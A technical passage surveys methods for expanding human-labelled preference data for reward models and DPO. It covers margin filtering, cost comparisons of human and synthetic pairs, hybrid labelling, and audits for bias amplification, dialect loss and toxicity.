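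The pairs with the largest margins aren't always the best, even for DPO. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generated 200 responses per prompt and compared ways of pairing them. Pairing responses about two standard deviations above and below the average reward usually worked better than pairing the highest and lowest. This fits the concern about West-of-N that extreme scores are often wrong. Pairs with small gaps did poorly, although none made the model worse than it was before DPO.

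A wide margin can also separate a bad answer from a terrible one. Advice to wash the shirt in warm water may score far above advice to boil it, but neither is a good way to treat a wine stain. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that if the data contain no excellent responses, DPO has no direct signal to make such responses more likely. A margin filter should therefore also require a minimum score for the chosen response.

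No single margin threshold works for every dataset. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reduces the weight of pairs beyond an upper limit, which it set at the 95th percentile of the gaps for one kind of data and the 99.9th for another. Using the higher percentile on the wrong dataset sharply reduced performance and led to repetitive text. A team can instead sort its human-checked sample by margin and find the point below which people agree with the labels little more than half the time. It should send pairs below that point to annotators if the budget allows and remove them otherwise. It should also check whose preferences it is removing, since *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found that margins for minority preferences stayed negative throughout DPO training.

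### Usefulness to the human-labelled data

Another approach is to select synthetic examples by whether training on them would also reduce the loss on real data. *Let Training Guide Selection* (Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called FROST. At each training step, FROST compares the gradient of a synthetic example (the direction in which that example would move the model's weights) with a running average of the gradients from real examples. If the two point the same way, the synthetic example should help. FROST keeps whole batches with moderate average scores and filters the other batches one example at a time.

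Wu and colleagues tested FROST on image classification, writing database queries and ranking advertisements, but not on preference pairs. For database queries, FROST dropped 20% of the synthetic data and reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% using all of it and 64.1% after dropping 20% at random. In advertising, adding all the synthetic data made predictions worse than using real data alone, while adding only the data FROST kept made them slightly better. In a short image experiment, batches with moderate scores led to higher accuracy (59.9%) than those with high scores (57.2%).

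The idea carries over to preference pairs fairly directly. For the linear reward model in the curvature theorem, the score of a synthetic pair would be:

usefulness = (1 − σ(m)) · ψᵀh

Here ψ is again the difference between the two responses' features, and h is the average of (1 − σ(m))ψ over the human-labelled pairs. A pair scores highly if it favours the same features as the human labels and the model hasn't yet learned it. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of ψ, and so of the score. FROST could therefore detect some wrong labels, which curvature can't do.

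With a seed set of 1,000 pairs, h would be noisy and would reflect any habits the annotators shared. A correct pair on a topic the seed set doesn't cover could score near zero, even though filling such gaps is one of the main reasons to generate new data.

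## How much augmented data to add and what it costs

After filtering, a team might have ten sound versions of each seed pair, but all ten share one human judgement. The nine rewordings can make a reward model less sensitive to wording, but they add no new opinions about which response is better.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they question several people from one school or clinic. People in a group tend to resemble each other, so each extra member adds less information than a stranger would. For n groups of k people, the equivalent number of unrelated people is:

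effective sample size = nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the same formula as for effective votes, with n groups instead of one panel of judges. ρ is the correlation within a group, which is 0 if its members are no more alike than members of different groups and 1 if they are identical. Littenberg and MacLean (2006) note in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* that measuring a second patient from a practice has no advantage if all its patients are identical.

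For 1,000 seed pairs with ten versions each, counting the original, and a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives 10,000 / 9.1, or about 1,100 independent pairs. The 9,000 added pairs therefore provide as much information as about 100 new independent pairs. The table shows how this changes with the correlation and the number of versions.

| Versions of each pair | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
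| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,333 | 1,053 | 1,005 |
| 5 | 1,667 | 1,087 | 1,008 |
| 10 | 1,818 | 1,099 | 1,009 |
| Unlimited | 2,000 | 1,111 | 1,010 |

The 0.9 is an assumption. In practice, most correlations within groups of people are between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. Versions of a preference pair are probably more correlated than pupils in a class, because they share a prompt, the advice and a label. The formula also describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to training. The correlation between paraphrases is 1 for label errors, because they all carry the same label, but it is presumably much lower for learning to ignore wording.

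A team can estimate the correlation for its own data. Suppose a reward model trained on ten versions of each of 500 seed pairs is as accurate on held-out human pairs as one trained on 600 unexpanded pairs. Then 5,000 / (1 + 9ρ) = 600, so ρ is about 0.81.

### Caps, weights and training order

At a correlation of 0.9, five versions of each pair already give 78% of the largest possible gain, so a low cap on versions loses little. Experiments on text classification also support modest numbers, though their results differ in detail. *EDA* (2019), which introduced a set of simple text edits, recommends 16 altered copies per example for a training set of 500, eight for 2,000 and four for 5,000 or more. In *Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025), five to eight paraphrases per sentence worked best. In *Fighting Randomness with Randomness* (2024), performance generally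 fell as the number of paraphrases rose and was lowest at ten. One suggested reason is that the model wrote all ten at once and used increasingly obscure words.

Augmentation can make a preference label wrong more easily than a class label, so a team should probably start near the bottom of these ranges and compare one, two and four versions on its validation set. The cap should apply to finished pairs, because combining two paraphrases of each response with the originals gives nine pairs.

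Giving each copy less weight in the loss is an alternative to deleting copies. OpenAI faced a similar problem with InstructGPT, the model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Shuffling these pairs into the dataset made the reward model overfit, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. The team therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses:

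loss for one prompt = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ(margin)

The same rule works for augmented pairs. If each of a pair's k versions has a weight of 1/k, the human judgement on that pair counts once, however many versions there are. In the MARS example with three seed pairs, the closest pair would then supply a third of the total weight instead of 82%.

Such weights don't change the balance if every seed pair has the same number of versions and there is no other data, because they shrink every term in the loss equally. The number of passes through the data then matters more. InstructGPT's reward model trained for a single pass because it quickly overfitted with more. One pass over ten versions of a pair already repeats the same human label ten times, so a training schedule that suited the seed set may be too long for the expanded one.

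Teams can also train on augmented pairs first and human pairs last. Training on human labels last can correct earlier mistakes, but the model may overfit if the final set is small. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) used two-stage training to compare passages of legislation. A model trained on 1,500 human-labelled pairs and 100,000 synthetic ones outperformed one trained on 3,305 human-labelled pairs alone. With all 3,305 human pairs, the gain levelled off at around 10,000 synthetic ones. These results support using both kinds of data, but they don't show whether training in separate stages works better than mixing the two.

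No mixing ratio is likely to suit every dataset. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), the best mixture for one type of rephrased web text was about 30% synthetic. For text rewritten as questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% to 30% as the models and datasets grew. Those experiments measured how well models predicted text, so these ratios may not carry over to preference pairs.

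### What $1,000 buys

Ratios also don't account for price. Banerjee and colleagues instead compared models trained on human and synthetic preference data under the same budget. They trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts. The main source of human data was HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and TL;DR for summaries.

Their synthetic pipeline had four steps:

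1. Pick a random persona and have an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model write a conversation of one to three turns, or a Reddit-style post, as that person might.
2. Have the same model write two responses to the last turn, or two summaries of the post.
3. Remove stray introductions, texts of unusual length and near-duplicates. This discarded about half of the generated conversations and posts.
4. Label each pair by the 32-vote majority described earlier, with Qwen-3-32B as the judge, and drop ties.

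The price of $1.30 per human pair comes from crowdworkers' pay in an earlier Anthropic project. A synthetic pair cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries, counting only the fees for running the models.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
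| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Almost all of the cost of the synthetic data came from the 32 votes on each pair. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, and judging those that passed the filters cost $1,053. With one vote instead of 32, a pair would cost about a twentieth of a cent.

Paraphrases with carried-over labels need no votes. At the same generation price, nine new versions of 1,000 seed pairs would cost about a dollar. If the correlation is 0.9, they add the equivalent of about 100 human pairs, which would cost $130, but spending a second dollar adds almost nothing. Having people check a sample of 300 pairs would cost $390, far more than generating all 9,000. The price of generation is therefore rarely a good reason to limit the number of copies.

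### Early gains and a plateau

Each model first learned to imitate the chosen responses and then trained on the pairs with DPO. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with the chosen responses in the test set. Banerjee and colleagues ran every configuration twice, with different samples of data, and the curves had the same shape both times.

Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending for helpfulness, and within the first $100 for summaries. After that, more data did little or made the models worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that data from one generator and one judge eventually adds nothing new.

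Human data improved the models much more slowly. Spending $1,000 or less on HelpSteer3 barely changed their helpfulness, and human data never beat synthetic data at the same price. The table compares the result from $13,000 of human data with the best result from synthetic data, which cost at most $1,000.

| Base model | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Synthetic better | Synthetic better |
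| Llama-3.1-8B | Human better | Synthetic better (72% against 59%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Human better | Synthetic better |

Training on small amounts of human data made Qwen's summaries worse. Its win rate was 41% before training, 20% after 230 pairs and 28% after 769. It recovered to 42% with 6,000 pairs and reached 53% with 12,000, which would cost $15,600. Banerjee and colleagues think a small dataset can degrade a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. Finishing the training with a few hundred human pairs could therefore also make a model worse.

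The number of pairs doesn't fully explain the result for summaries. About $200 buys 10,300 synthetic summary pairs, slightly more than the 10,000 human pairs in the $13,000 set, and most of the synthetic gain came from the first $100. Pair for pair, the synthetic data were probably at least as useful by this measure. One reason may be the age of the summaries in TL;DR, which dates from 2020. A current judge may rate a model trained to imitate them below one trained on a newer model's summaries. The experiment compares whole datasets, so it can't isolate the value of a human label.

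### Mixtures, warning signs and a weak human dataset

Banerjee and colleagues also divided $13,000 between human and synthetic data, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that the helpfulness data contained nearly seven of them for every human pair at the 95% split, and 1.3 at the 99% split.

Mixtures of human and synthetic data almost always did worse than the better of the two alone, and several did worse than either. Llama's summaries won 52% to 56% of comparisons when it was trained on mixed data, against 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone. Qwen came closest to an exception on helpfulness, where single runs at two of the splits slightly beat the best human-only result, but the averages did not.

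This comparison somewhat disadvantages the mixtures because it uses each pure source's best result across several budgets, but the gap for Llama is too large for that alone to explain. Mixed training also produced unusually short summaries. They averaged 37 tokens, compared with 92 after synthetic training and 213 after training on TL;DR, so shuffling two datasets with different styles evidently didn't produce a compromise between them.

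Banerjee and colleagues measured the share of responses that ended mid-sentence, which gave some warning that more synthetic data had stopped helping. This share rose from 5.5% to 17.5% when Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped at $1,000, and from 1.6% to 8.1% as Llama's summaries declined. Wherever the win rate changed by more than one point, the share moved in the opposite direction.

A team can compute this rate on a fixed set of prompts at every checkpoint and run a full evaluation if it jumps. A flat rate doesn't show that further training is safe. The measure also doesn't work for models trained on TL;DR, where a missing final full stop doesn't indicate a problem because many of the human-written summaries lack one.

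Models trained for helpfulness on one human dataset, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), did worse than their untrained baselines in all three model families. SHP infers preferences from Reddit scores, treating a comment as better than another if it was posted later but still scored higher. People upvote jokes as well as useful answers, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's replies. Keeping only four question-and-answer communities, requiring a large gap in scores and allowing one pair per post didn't fix the problem. Before buying or expanding a human dataset, a team should find out whether its annotators were asked to judge responses and, if so, by what criteria.

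The main limitation of the study is that a language model judged which answers were better. Two of the researchers checked its choices on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge's choices matched theirs 72% and 76% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the judge's choices matched theirs 78% and 66% of the time, but the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time. With 50 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of six or seven percentage points. A judge biased towards the style of other language models would also give synthetic data an advantage that people might not.

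The synthetic data was not generated from a human seed set, so the experiment compares buying human data with generating a separate dataset. It does not test how far to expand pairs that people have already labelled. The models were also small, so a stronger generator might raise the plateau.

### When a few human labels help

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) gradually replaced human training examples with synthetic ones for fact checking and question answering, keeping the total number fixed. On almost all of their eight datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples did little harm, but replacing the last 10% lowered performance considerably. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including just 125 human ones reliably gave better performance than using only synthetic data.

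Their estimates also suggest that the conflict with the fixed-budget study is smaller than it looks. On WANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, 200 human examples were as useful as about 17,700 synthetic ones. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices for helpfulness, the human examples would cost $260 and the synthetic ones $180, so synthetic data would be cheaper even though each human example was as useful as 88 synthetic ones. On FairyTaleQA, a set of questions about stories, the median estimate was about 36,900 synthetic examples, which would cost $376, so human data would be cheaper. These equivalents are extrapolated from a fitted curve and are very uncertain.

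*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) also found an early plateau when training text classifiers. Synthetic and human examples were about equally useful up to 100 examples. Beyond that, human data kept improving the models, while the gains from synthetic data began to level off.

### Sending the right pairs to people

Hybrid labelling uses a language model for most pairs and asks people about the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried to find the pairs that the language model had labelled wrongly. Their method works as follows:

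1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on its labels.
2. The program sorts the pairs by margin. It flips the labels with the most negative margins, since these strongly contradict the general pattern, and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people.
3. A new reward model trains on the human-labelled pairs, each repeated several times, and on the machine-labelled pairs with large margins. The doubtful pairs in between are left out at first.
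4. After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset.

People labelled 6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF and 7% of those in TL;DR. The table shows how often models trained with DPO on the resulting labels beat the model they started from, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
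| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Human labels on random pairs helped only a little, and most of them went to pairs that GPT-4o had already labeled correctly. The small gain is consistent with the fixed-budget study, where mixing gave poor results.

The weight given to human labels also mattered. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, the reward model reached 87.7% accuracy after five rounds when human labels were repeated and doubtful pairs were left out. With neither step, it reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels. Repeating each human label four times worked better overall than using it once or eight times. This is compatible with giving paraphrases less weight, because repeating human labels increases their influence relative to machine labels, while uneven numbers of paraphrases give some human judgements more influence than others.

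The accuracies in this study are surprisingly high. Banerjee and colleagues cite 63% agreement between annotators for HH-RLHF. If two annotators from the same pool agree that rarely, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match a single annotator's label at most 76% of the time. An accuracy near 90% suggests that the "human" labels in this experiment were much more consistent than ordinary ones. Real annotators would probably give noisier answers on the doubtful pairs, which would make repeating those answers four times riskier.

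Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, choose pairs by how wrong the machine label is likely to be. If p is the labelling model's probability that a person prefers response A, and μ is the average probability from three other models, the expected error is:

expected error = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If the labelling model gives A a probability of 0.9, the expected error is 0.09 when the other models agree and 0.49 when they average 0.4. If the labelling model gives a probability of 0.5, the expected error is always 0.25. The method therefore ranks a confident label above an uncertain one when the other models' predictions differ sharply from the confident label, whereas MARS would give the uncertain pair more copies.

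The full method also prioritizes people whose preferences the machine labels represent badly. With human labels on 20% of the pairs, it closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training only on machine labels and training only on correct labels. However, the "human" labels were the recorded preferences of simulated personas, so the experiment tests how well the method chooses pairs but not how hard it is to get reliable answers from people.

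A seed set can also be used to train a labeller. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, used up to 500 human-labelled pairs to train a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations. The classifier then labelled up to 50,000 other pairs. Training on these labels consistently worked better than training on the original pairs, although the classifier was right only 57% to 62% of the time on HH-RLHF. The new pairs supplied more varied prompts and responses than paraphrases of the original pairs could. The labels still depended on at most 500 human judgements, so the classifier could spread any bias in them across the dataset.

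Human labels can also guide a language model that labels data. In the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues found that showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the reward model's score by 0.9 points in a single round.

Unlike the failed fixed-budget mixtures, these methods use human labels to correct machine labels. In RLTHF, both kinds of label apply to the same collection of responses, so adding human labels corrects mistakes without introducing a second writing style. In the mixtures, the human pairs had different prompts and responses, and nobody chose them to correct the synthetic ones. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a small amount of targeted human data could raise the plateau reached with synthetic data.

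A team that has a seed set can test this cheaply. It could keep doubling the number of synthetic pairs until accuracy on its validation pairs stops improving by more than the standard error. It could then spend $260 on human labels for 200 pairs where the reward model and the machine label disagree, and compare the result with that from labelling 200 random pairs. If the targeted labels do no better, the selection step isn't worth keeping.

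## Checking for amplified annotator bias and toxicity

Good accuracy on the validation pairs doesn't rule out bias in the expanded data. The same annotators labelled the validation pairs and the seed set, so a model that copies their habits will do well on both. Finding a bias takes an audit that compares the data before and after each expansion step. The audit has to show whether the expansion copied a bias from the seed set at the same strength or amplified it.

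### How a filter strengthens a bias

Suppose annotators chose the longer response in 60% of the seed pairs. If a team makes ten versions of every pair, and rewording doesn't change which response is longer, the longer response is still the chosen one in 60% of the new pairs.

A filter can raise that share. If the team trains a reward model on the seed pairs and uses it as a filter, it will tend to trust labels that favour longer responses. Say it keeps 90% of the pairs in which the longer response wins and 60% of the rest. Out of 1,000 pairs, it keeps 540 of the first 600 and 240 of the other 400, so the longer response now wins in 69% of the data. If the team generates new pairs in these proportions and filters them the same way, the share reaches 77%. The pattern is easier to see with odds:

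new odds = old odds × (keep rate where the longer response wins / keep rate for the rest)

| Filtering rounds | Longer response wins | Odds | Margin from length alone |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 69% | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 77% | 3.38 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 84% | 5.06 | 1.62 |

The last column is the margin a reward model would converge to in training if it could use only length. It equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so each round adds 0.41. If the filter were retrained on each new dataset, it would probably favour length more each time, and the margin would grow faster.

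The starting figure of 60% is realistic. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a language model told to prefer longer responses matches 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% of those in PRISM, two datasets of human comparisons.

Training can amplify a bias even without a filter. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.41 higher. That margin corresponds to people choosing the longer answer 60% of the time, but a program that keeps the higher-scoring answer would choose it every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same problem for agreement with the user. If raters tend to prefer the agreeing response in pairs where only one response agrees, the learned reward favours agreement, and further training can make agreement more common. An audit should therefore calculate label rates only from pairs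 whose responses differ on the feature being checked.

Adding data does not by itself prevent bias amplification. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that in earlier research, amplification did not rise or fall steadily with dataset size.

### What annotators bring to the labels

In harmlessness comparisons, the label depends on what the annotator finds offensive. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured how much people in the United States differ on this. In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 social media posts. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post.

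In the first study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts expressing prejudice against Black people as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. For posts written in African American English, the correlation between racist beliefs and racism ratings was only 0.09, and Black and white annotators did not differ detectably in how offensive they found these posts. In the second study, where posts could also contain swearwords, conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as somewhat more offensive and more racist.

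These results suggest that recruiting annotators of different races would not be enough to balance the labels. A team would also need to ask about their attitudes, which could be quick, since Sap and colleagues used a single question for each attitude in their second study. However, their participants rated single posts, so we are only inferring that attitudes affect preference labels too. The effect should be largest for pairs in which one response contains a prejudiced remark.

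A toxicity detector can pass such judgements on to every pair it filters. On the prejudiced posts, scores from Perspective API, a widely used detector, correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

### Reward models and African American Language

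Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language. They used rules to convert the prompts and responses in 1,843 non-code RewardBench pairs from mainstream American English. Every model was less accurate on the converted pairs, by four points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored the mainstream version of an answer higher on average than its converted version, even when the prompt was in African American Language.

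Awkward text may explain some of this. Speakers who checked one of the two sets of rules gave its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. The test also reuses the original pairs' labels, because nobody judged the converted pairs. On pairs of human-written texts, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two favoured neither. Those texts were mostly tweets without prompts, unlike what reward models normally score. The accuracy loss matters most for augmentation, because a reward model with this weakness will make more mistakes when it filters dialect pairs.

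### Length, flattery and a judge's own style

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared biases in training data with biases in models for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to add the feature, then rewrote them again without it, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people judged each pair. The researchers then tested four reward models and three language-model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

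All four reward models were trained on the same Skywork collection, and the team examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one response used a list, it was the chosen response 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. In the rewritten pairs, the models scored the list version higher 89.5% of the time. This increase isn't strong evidence of amplification, because people also liked the lists more in those pairs, and the models favoured them about as often as people did. The evidence is better for jargon and vagueness, where the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs.

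Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Judges particularly favored flattery, choosing the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Judge labels also tend to make models' answers longer. When Geng and colleagues replaced labels based on model size with labels from GPT-4o, the trained model's answers grew by about 200 characters. The effect can build up over repeated rounds of training. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier methods produced answers of 2,400 to 3,300 tokens by their third round, while their length-adjusted win rates stopped improving. Long answers are common in generated data even before judging. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that language models' responses were less varied than human ones and about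 three times as long.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that this is hard to measure because a judge may choose its own answer when that answer is better. Human votes on the same pairs can help separate bias from quality. If the judge picks its own answers 70% of the time and people pick them 60% of the time, self-preference accounts for about ten percentage points. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that the bias can extend to related models, so choosing another judge from the same family may not remove it.

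### Dialect lost in rewording

Rewording can make a dialect much rarer in the data even if every seed pair gets the same number of copies. Suppose 3% of the seed pairs contain dialect, and the paraphraser writes only standard English. If it adds nine reworded versions of each pair, only 0.3% of the dataset contains dialect. The labels may all be correct, but the model has much less chance to learn what good and bad answers look like in that dialect.

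Recent models push writing towards one style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude improve personal stories and measured 13 features of the writing. The revisions moved towards polished, formal prose. Contractions became rarer in transcripts of speech but slightly more common in stories that were already formal, so the two kinds of text became more alike. GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged sentences while Claude split them, so using several paraphrasers would vary the sentence structure but might not preserve informal speech.

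Rewriting can weaken other traces of the writer as well. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), a language model rewrote whole research abstracts, much as a paraphraser rewrites responses, and the author's native language became harder to identify. A prompt that asks for the same style might preserve more of these traces, but the team would have to test this.

Restoring the dialect by machine is risky. *DialectLLM* (2026) observes that rule-based conversion often exaggerates a dialect's features, and that native speakers convert text well but cost too much to use at scale. Exaggerated text is already common on the web. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), speakers of African American Language examined texts from C4, a large web collection, that had features of the dialect, and judged that 51% were probably not written by native speakers.

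### Harmless text that filters remove

*Data Caricatures* also tested 16 filters that developers use to clean training data, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream English. The direction of the error depends on the filter and the dialect, so a single figure for "dialect" would hide these differences. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image prompts. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell by 7.5 points for Jamaican English. Another filter missed more toxic prompts when they were in dialect.

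Mentioning a minority can also trigger a filter. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined web sentences that at least one of four training-data filters had flagged. The table shows how often four systems flagged sentences that mentioned cisgender or transgender people. The last three systems are language models that developers use to block unsafe text.

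| System | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---:|---:|
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The rates are high partly because these sentences had already triggered a filter. Two students annotated 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that the three safety models flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate the usual false-alarm rate, but it does suggest that the systems often react to words instead of harm.

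Topic can explain part of the difference in how often a filter removes mentions of different groups. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), the list of sexual words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The most commonly removed occupation among the women was pornographic actor. A quality filter that compared pages with a curated web collection removed more mentions of Western men (44.6%) than of Western women (33.1%). Comparing groups within the same topic can show whether a filter's removals depend on the group mentioned or on the topic.

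All these filters processed web pages or prompts, so the evidence about preference pairs is indirect. The risk is probably similar when a team applies the same tools to responses.

### Harmful responses as contrasts

To learn that a safe answer is better than a dangerous or insulting one, a model needs pairs in which the harmful answer is rejected. A filter that deletes every pair containing toxic text would remove these pairs. A toxic chosen response, however, is a serious fault, especially with DPO, which trains the model to write it. The team should therefore measure toxicity separately for chosen and rejected responses.

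*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open NVIDIA model, describes two kinds of safety pair. For harmful prompts, the chosen response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. For harmless prompts, the chosen response is a safe answer and the rejected one is an unnecessary refusal. The responses come from five models, and a classifier checks them. Training only on the first kind of pair could teach a model that refusing is always better.

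A paraphraser trained to avoid harmful text can spoil these pairs by softening the rejected response. Suppose the chosen answer to the wine question is "Rinse it in cold water", and the rejected one is "Blot it, then rinse it in cold water, you idiot." The annotator rejected the second answer because of the insult. If the paraphraser drops the insult, the rejected response becomes polite and more complete than the chosen one, and the label is wrong. If the paraphraser removes only some of the harm, the label may still be right, but the contrast between the responses is weaker.

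A refusal does more damage, because if the paraphraser replies to a dangerous text with "I can't help with that" and the program saves the reply as the new rejected response, training on the pair teaches the model that refusing a dangerous request is the worse choice.

Safety-trained models can refuse to translate toxic text. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta found that Llama 3.1 8B sometimes did so, and that further training on translation data reduced refusals in every language they tested. The program they used to detect refusals was more reliable in some languages than in others. People who checked a sample of the outputs it flagged agreed with all the flags for German and Thai but only 40% for Levantine Arabic. A team should therefore read some of the flagged outputs before discarding them.

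Softening is harder to detect than refusal because the output looks like a normal paraphrase and some of the harm may be implied. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) improved the retention of toxic language when translating Singapore's colloquial English, but warns that translation can still lose toxicity that depends on context.

Generating new toxic responses causes other problems. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 tended to avoid writing explicitly toxic text or failed to produce it. When models do comply, their output can be repetitive. In *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) had models write toxic versions of neutral sentences, then trained a smaller model on the pairs to remove toxicity. The smaller model scored 0.481 on a combined measure of style, meaning and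 fluency when trained with human-written toxic text, compared with 0.428 to 0.459 when trained with machine-written versions of the same sentences.

Pletenev and colleagues blame the poor scores on a narrow vocabulary of insults. One generator used a single swearword 15,413 times, while the most common swearword in the human data appeared 6,080 times. But the number of different insults doesn't fully explain the scores, since Llama 3 72B used 293 and led to a better result than Llama 3 8B, which used 342. Heavy repetition of one word may matter more. In a preference dataset, such repetition could let a reward model reject harmful answers just by detecting the swearword, and so miss harm expressed politely.

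Transformations can also add toxicity to clean text, but the risk from translation seems low. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) tested four translation systems on harmless sentences in 207 languages, and a classifier flagged less than 1.5% of translations for added toxicity. At that rate, up to 150 of 10,000 translated responses could still be flagged, so the responses labeled "chosen" are worth checking.

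### Evidence from before and after augmentation

Most direct measurements are of length, such as the shift towards shorter chosen responses measured in RRM. No study appears to have compared the same preference dataset before and after paraphrasing, translation or filtering to measure the effects on dialect, annotator groups or toxicity.

The closest evidence on demographic groups comes from other tasks. *Cyborg Data* (2025) trained an essay-grading model on a mix of original and machine-generated scores. As the machine-generated share rose, the scores in the training data became less generous to students in each demographic group the paper examined, including disabled students and English learners.

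Augmentation can also shift a model's bias in the opposite direction from the bias in the added data. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) replaced half of 89,600 biographies with deliberately biased ones written by a language model. After training, GPT-4o-mini recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women, and recommended fewer men for jobs. The researchers suspect that the model's earlier alignment training caused this. Because augmentation may not strengthen the bias a team expects, the team has to measure bias at each step.

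### The audit

To audit the process, the team tracks each seed pair by its identifier and, after every step, counts the surviving pairs by annotator group, dialect, topic and length difference. The invented figures below are for 1,000 seed pairs, 60 of which contain dialect, with four reworded versions of each seed pair.

| Stage | Other pairs | Pairs from dialect seeds | Share from dialect seeds | Share still in dialect |
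|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Seed set | 940 | 60 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| After rewording | 3,760 | 240 | 6.0% | 2.4% |
| After filtering | 2,820 | 108 | 3.7% | 1.1% |

Rewording caused most of the damage, although counting pairs only by their seed would not have revealed this. The filter then kept 45% of the pairs from dialect seeds and 75% of the other pairs.

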